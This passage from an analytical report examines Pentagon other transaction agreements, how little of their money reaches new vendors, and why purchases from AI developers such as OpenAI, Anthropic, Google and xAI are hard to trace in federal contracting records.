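Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a process by December 2025 to track the number and value of other transaction awards to nontraditional contractors and small businesses, including awards made through consortia. If the process works, its data could replace the participation field with the actual share of dollars that goes to these firms.

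### Nearly all the money went to existing vendors

The participation figure also doesn't measure whether the firms are new. Bresler and Bresler (2020), in *The Effect of Defense-Sponsored Innovation Programs on the Military's Industrial Base*, checked whether each recipient of an other transaction agreement from fiscal 2010 to 2019 had an earlier Pentagon contract. Existing vendors received between 90% and 99.7% of the money each year. In fiscal 2019, 84 of the 420 recipients (20%) were newcomers, and they received $227 million of the $7.4 billion, or 3%.

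Both findings can be true at once, because a project led by Alder would have significant nontraditional participation and its money would go to an existing vendor.

Bresler and Bresler acknowledge a large gap in their 2020 study. About 67% of the money went to consortium managers, and Bresler and Bresler could not trace what the managers passed on. If a manager with an earlier contract gave $5 million to a start-up that had never worked for the Pentagon, the $5 million would be recorded as going to an existing vendor. But the result doesn't depend entirely on the consortia. Newcomers received about $569 million over the decade. Even if all of it came from the traceable $5.8 billion awarded outside consortia, their share of that money would be just under 10%.

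The gap in the data has narrowed since June 2022, when the government added fields to FPDS for the consortium members that do the work. GAO checked 2,431 records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that 84% named the right members. The rest wrongly named the consortium manager, but accounted for only about 6% of consortium money. The recipients under some agreements are still missing because officials add each new project as a modification, and FPDS automatically copies the original entry. Still, someone could probably repeat the 2020 study for recent years with far fewer gaps. They would have to treat the managers' fees separately, since GAO found earlier that selected managers kept between 0.7% and 21.3% of the value of project awards.

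### A consulting deal among the prototypes

These totals can include agreements that involve nothing most people would call a prototype. Davis and Faturechi (2026) report in *The Pentagon Gave $350 Million in Contracts to a Firm Closely Tied* that the Pentagon signed a $281 million consulting agreement with Alvarez & Marsal Federal in June 2026, without competition. The firm was to advise the Pentagon office of George Kollitides, a longtime partner at an affiliated private equity company. A securities filing in April still listed Kollitides as a senior adviser at the private equity company, months after Kollitides had started at the Pentagon. The consulting firm had already received a $67 million deal.

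The $281 million deal was an other transaction agreement, and Davis and Faturechi report that experts were shocked by its size and by the use of this authority for consulting. The work may have qualified because the legal definition of a prototype includes a business process. If officials recorded it as a prototype, it will appear in the fiscal 2026 figures, as will some of the 20 agreements that Space Systems Command signed with 12 firms for space-based missile interceptors. According to CSIS, those firms include Quindar, a satellite software company founded in 2022.

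One agreement can't show how common such deals are, and $281 million is only about 1.5% of the fiscal 2024 total. But it is more than all 84 newcomers together received through other transactions in fiscal 2019.

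## What the records show about AI and software companies

Sanders does not appear to have published an estimate of how much the Pentagon buys from AI or software companies. The 2024 paper has no category for them. Dahlgren (2024) thanks Sanders among many colleagues and reviewers in the CSIS report *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, but Sanders was not an author. Sanders came closest to the subject in a study of how a weapon's design affects whether a software company can sell a part of it.

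### Open interfaces and software suppliers

When one company owns the connections between a helicopter's parts, the Army has to go through that company for every upgrade, even if another firm has a better navigation program. In *Open for Business*, Sanders, Matchett and colleagues (2022) studied the Pentagon's attempt to change this with "modular open systems", which are built from replaceable parts connected through shared standards. CSIS's *Readiness for Open Systems*, an earlier brief by Sanders and Holderness, gives IBM personal computers and Android phones as commercial models. Since 2017 Congress has required open interfaces in major weapons programs.

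The number of firms that can compete depends partly on how finely the standards divide the system. Under one standard, a box containing a radio and its antenna would become a set of hardware cards plus an antenna that several functions share. A company that writes signal-processing software might then compete to supply that software without building a radio.

But the same split can deter commercial firms. A company that sells the complete radio to private customers would have to separate its product into parts for one buyer. Some commercial software also has license terms that work only when it is part of a larger product, not a separate module.

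A plurality of vendors in the study worried most about intellectual property. They feared that the Pentagon would demand source code without a license, or that their code would end up with a competitor. One asked whether a single software sale would let every part of the government use the product. Sanders and colleagues suggested that the Pentagon secure the rights it needs to connect and replace a module, and leave the vendor more of the rights to what is inside it. They also wanted more use of licenses for regularly updated software, but warned that commercial licenses are "often explicitly not designed for military use". In 2026 the Pentagon lost one of its main AI suppliers because of a dispute over terms of use.

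The study draws on 16 interviews, covering ten vendors, and 63 survey responses, mostly from members of a consortium for military helicopters and similar aircraft. Only three respondents described their organization as a new entrant, and few came from nontraditional firms. These established suppliers were comfortable with many kinds of contract. Sanders and colleagues thought the choice of contract might matter more to nontraditional firms, but had little direct evidence from those firms.

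The 2022 paper gives a plausible account of how software firms could enter the defense market, but it doesn't show that they have. Two years later, Sanders and colleagues wrote that there was still no simple way to measure how widely programs had adopted open systems. They suggested that FPDS could track adoption, which would also show outside firms where they might sell compatible products.

### Why AI companies are hard to find

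FPDS codes describe purchases in broad terms, and the research codes have become less informative. They once distinguished defense research by type of platform, such as aircraft or ships, but in recent years they have specified only the phase of research. Research on an AI pilot and research on a jet engine could therefore have the same code. Sanders and colleagues noticed the change because it partly explained a 17% rise in "other knowledge-based services" in fiscal 2023, a rise they called "somewhat deceptive".

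Searching the written descriptions for "artificial intelligence" would find some of the missing work, but also much else. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) includes an agreement with OpenAI, with about $2.0 million obligated at the start. It also includes $5.8 million for a year of consulting and program management from Echelon Services, partly to support AI applications in contract administration. A keyword search would count both awards and attribute nearly three times as much money to Echelon as to OpenAI.

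A bigger problem is that the Pentagon often gets access to AI models through another company. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, which won approval for the highest classification level months before OpenAI signed its own agreement, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). R&D World reported that Anthropic's Claude models were available on secure government systems from November 2024 through the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business.

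Palantir also runs the Maven Smart System, which the military used for targeting in its 2026 war with Iran. The journalist Jack Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Anthropic supplied the system's language model support. If the Pentagon pays Palantir for the whole system, a count by recipient would list all of the money under Palantir, including any it passes on to Anthropic.

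Subcontract records could in principle fill this gap, but they are not secure. Poulson reports that a security researcher inserted two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI into the official databases and said the amounts could have been anything.

Dollar totals can also miss heavy use of a product. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced that it would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Another of its deals made Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, available for 42 cents per organization (GSA, 2025). Thousands of officials could use these models every day and add almost nothing to a total like Sanders's.

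These records are now harder for outsiders to check. Poulson writes that other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the main public spending site, and that the government began redirecting the FPDS website to a different system in late February 2026. Viewing some records on that system requires an account. The old data feed still worked when Poulson wrote, so researchers could have repeated Sanders's method then, but a casual reader would have struggled to look up a single agreement.

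### Four agreements worth up to $800 million

A few direct agreements appear under the developers' own names or similar ones. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. According to CDAO (2025), each award had a ceiling of $200 million and was meant to develop "agentic" uses of AI, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. Anthropic describes its award as a two-year prototype agreement under other transaction authority.

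The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each of these contracts at the outset, though news reports often called them $200 million contracts. The Department of War gives that figure in the same terms for Google and OpenAI. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract data, lists it for the other two, Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and a company called AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*).

AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting name. CDAO announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The four agreements have consecutive numbers, and the recipients are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase. Neither the Pentagon's notice nor the HigherGov page mentions xAI, so anyone searching the records for that name would miss the agreement.

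The ceilings add up to $800 million and the initial obligations to about $8 million. Compared with the $13.6 billion that Sanders and colleagues found for all prototype agreements in fiscal 2023, these are:

$$\frac{800}{13{,}600} \approx 5.9\% \qquad\qquad \frac{8}{13{,}600} \approx 0.06\%$$

The first ratio compares ceilings with one year's obligations, so it overstates the agreements' importance. The second ratio compares the same kind of amount, although from different fiscal years.

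The OpenAI agreement had hardly grown by March 31, 2026, when its HigherGov entry, *HQ08832590012*, was last updated. The entry still shows $2.0 million obligated, and the potential value had risen by one dollar, from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. The end date was extended by a year to June 2027. The $200 million ceiling appears in the entry only in the text of the Pentagon's press notice, so a researcher who took ceilings from the data fields would conclude that OpenAI's agreement was fully funded and worth $2 million. The other three entries date from August 2025, so they cannot show whether those firms have received more since.

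OpenAI's largest direct federal payment came from a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters. Poulson found the contract, which had gone almost unnoticed while the press covered the $200 million agreement.

*The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) puts the Pentagon's spending on adopting new technologies at tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers far more than language models, but it suggests that the direct agreements are a poor guide to who earns money from military AI.

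### Whether the four firms counted as nontraditional

All four HigherGov entries, including *HQ08832590013* for Google, carry the label "Non-Traditional Significant Participation". Like the GAO figures discussed earlier, this label describes the agreement, not the status of the company that signed it. The difference probably matters little here, because the entries list no subcontracts, so the nontraditional participant was presumably the developer itself. The entries also mark each agreement as exempt from the cost accounting standards and each recipient as a large business.

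The four developers are thus close to the usual idea of a nontraditional contractor, a large firm that builds technology mainly for private customers. But these agreements would not have counted toward an estimate like Sanders's $94.7 billion for nontraditional contractors, because Sanders and colleagues counted other transactions separately. Money spent on the same models through Palantir or Microsoft could count as nontraditional or traditional, depending on the accounting status of the company that held the contract.

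The agreements may matter more for the follow-on production they could lead to. The entries show that the Pentagon chose all four firms competitively, so each could win that work without a new competition. Booz Allen Hamilton, a long-established government consultant, received up to $96.1 million this way to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners, according to the notice that announced OpenAI's agreement. That award is an ordinary contract, so a count of other transactions would not include it.

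### A supplier leaves and others replace it

Anthropic's direct relationship with the Pentagon broke down within eight months. The company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated it a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracting, according to Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

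OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon at the end of the same week, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI says the agreement covers the use of advanced AI on classified systems. xAI also reached a deal for the use of Grok on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. MLex's *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* reports that the Pentagon, while still fighting Anthropic in court, announced agreements with seven AI companies to connect their products to classified networks.

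Someone counting new awards could easily miss these changes. A Google spokesperson described the company's latest Pentagon deal as an amendment to its existing contract, according to a Reuters story carried by Rappler. An amendment would not add a new agreement to the data. The OpenAI prototype entry, updated a month after the February deal, shows no significant new money. The Pentagon may be paying for the classified work under another agreement or through a cloud provider.

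Replacing Claude inside military systems took longer than signing contracts with its competitors. In October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited reports of trouble removing Claude from critical systems. Open interfaces are supposed to prevent this kind of dependence on one supplier, which arose here with a commercial AI company that had only recently started selling to the military. A standard interface would make models easier to swap, but it probably wouldn't be enough by itself. System integrators, the companies that assemble a system from its parts, told Sanders and colleagues in 2022 that parts can all meet a standard and still not work well together.

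### A wider opening or a few successful firms

These events could mean that the market is opening. Four AI developers got direct agreements in 2025, and when the Pentagon fell out with one of them, several others were ready to step in. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that small defense AI startups were suddenly getting calls from generals, military commands and investors. Those calls show demand, but they may not lead to contracts.

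Similarly, defense startups won 1.3% of the Pentagon's contracts to defense firms in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 0.6%, according to Govini, a defense data company. This measure isn't specific to AI, and it can't be compared with Sanders and colleagues' 21% for nontraditional contractors, a much broader category.

A share this small can double because of one or two companies. If defense firms as a group received $200 billion, startups' money would rise from $1.2 billion to $2.6 billion. A single large award could supply most of the extra $1.4 billion while hundreds of other startups gained nothing.

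The NatSec100, the nonprofit Silicon Valley Defense Group's list of leading venture-backed national security companies, gives some reason to suspect this, because SpaceX and a few others dominate its data. A list of leading companies can't show how many others tried and failed, but this one shows that success is very uneven even near the top.

For developers of the most advanced models, the evidence better fits a few firms entering the defense market than the market opening to AI companies in general. The named winners are among the best-funded technology companies in the world, and much of their access came through Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, which already sold to the government. Smaller AI companies may be doing better than this suggests, since they may work as subcontractors or under product codes that don't identify their work. A fairer test would be to remove the five largest recipients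 from Govini's startup total and see whether the share still doubled.
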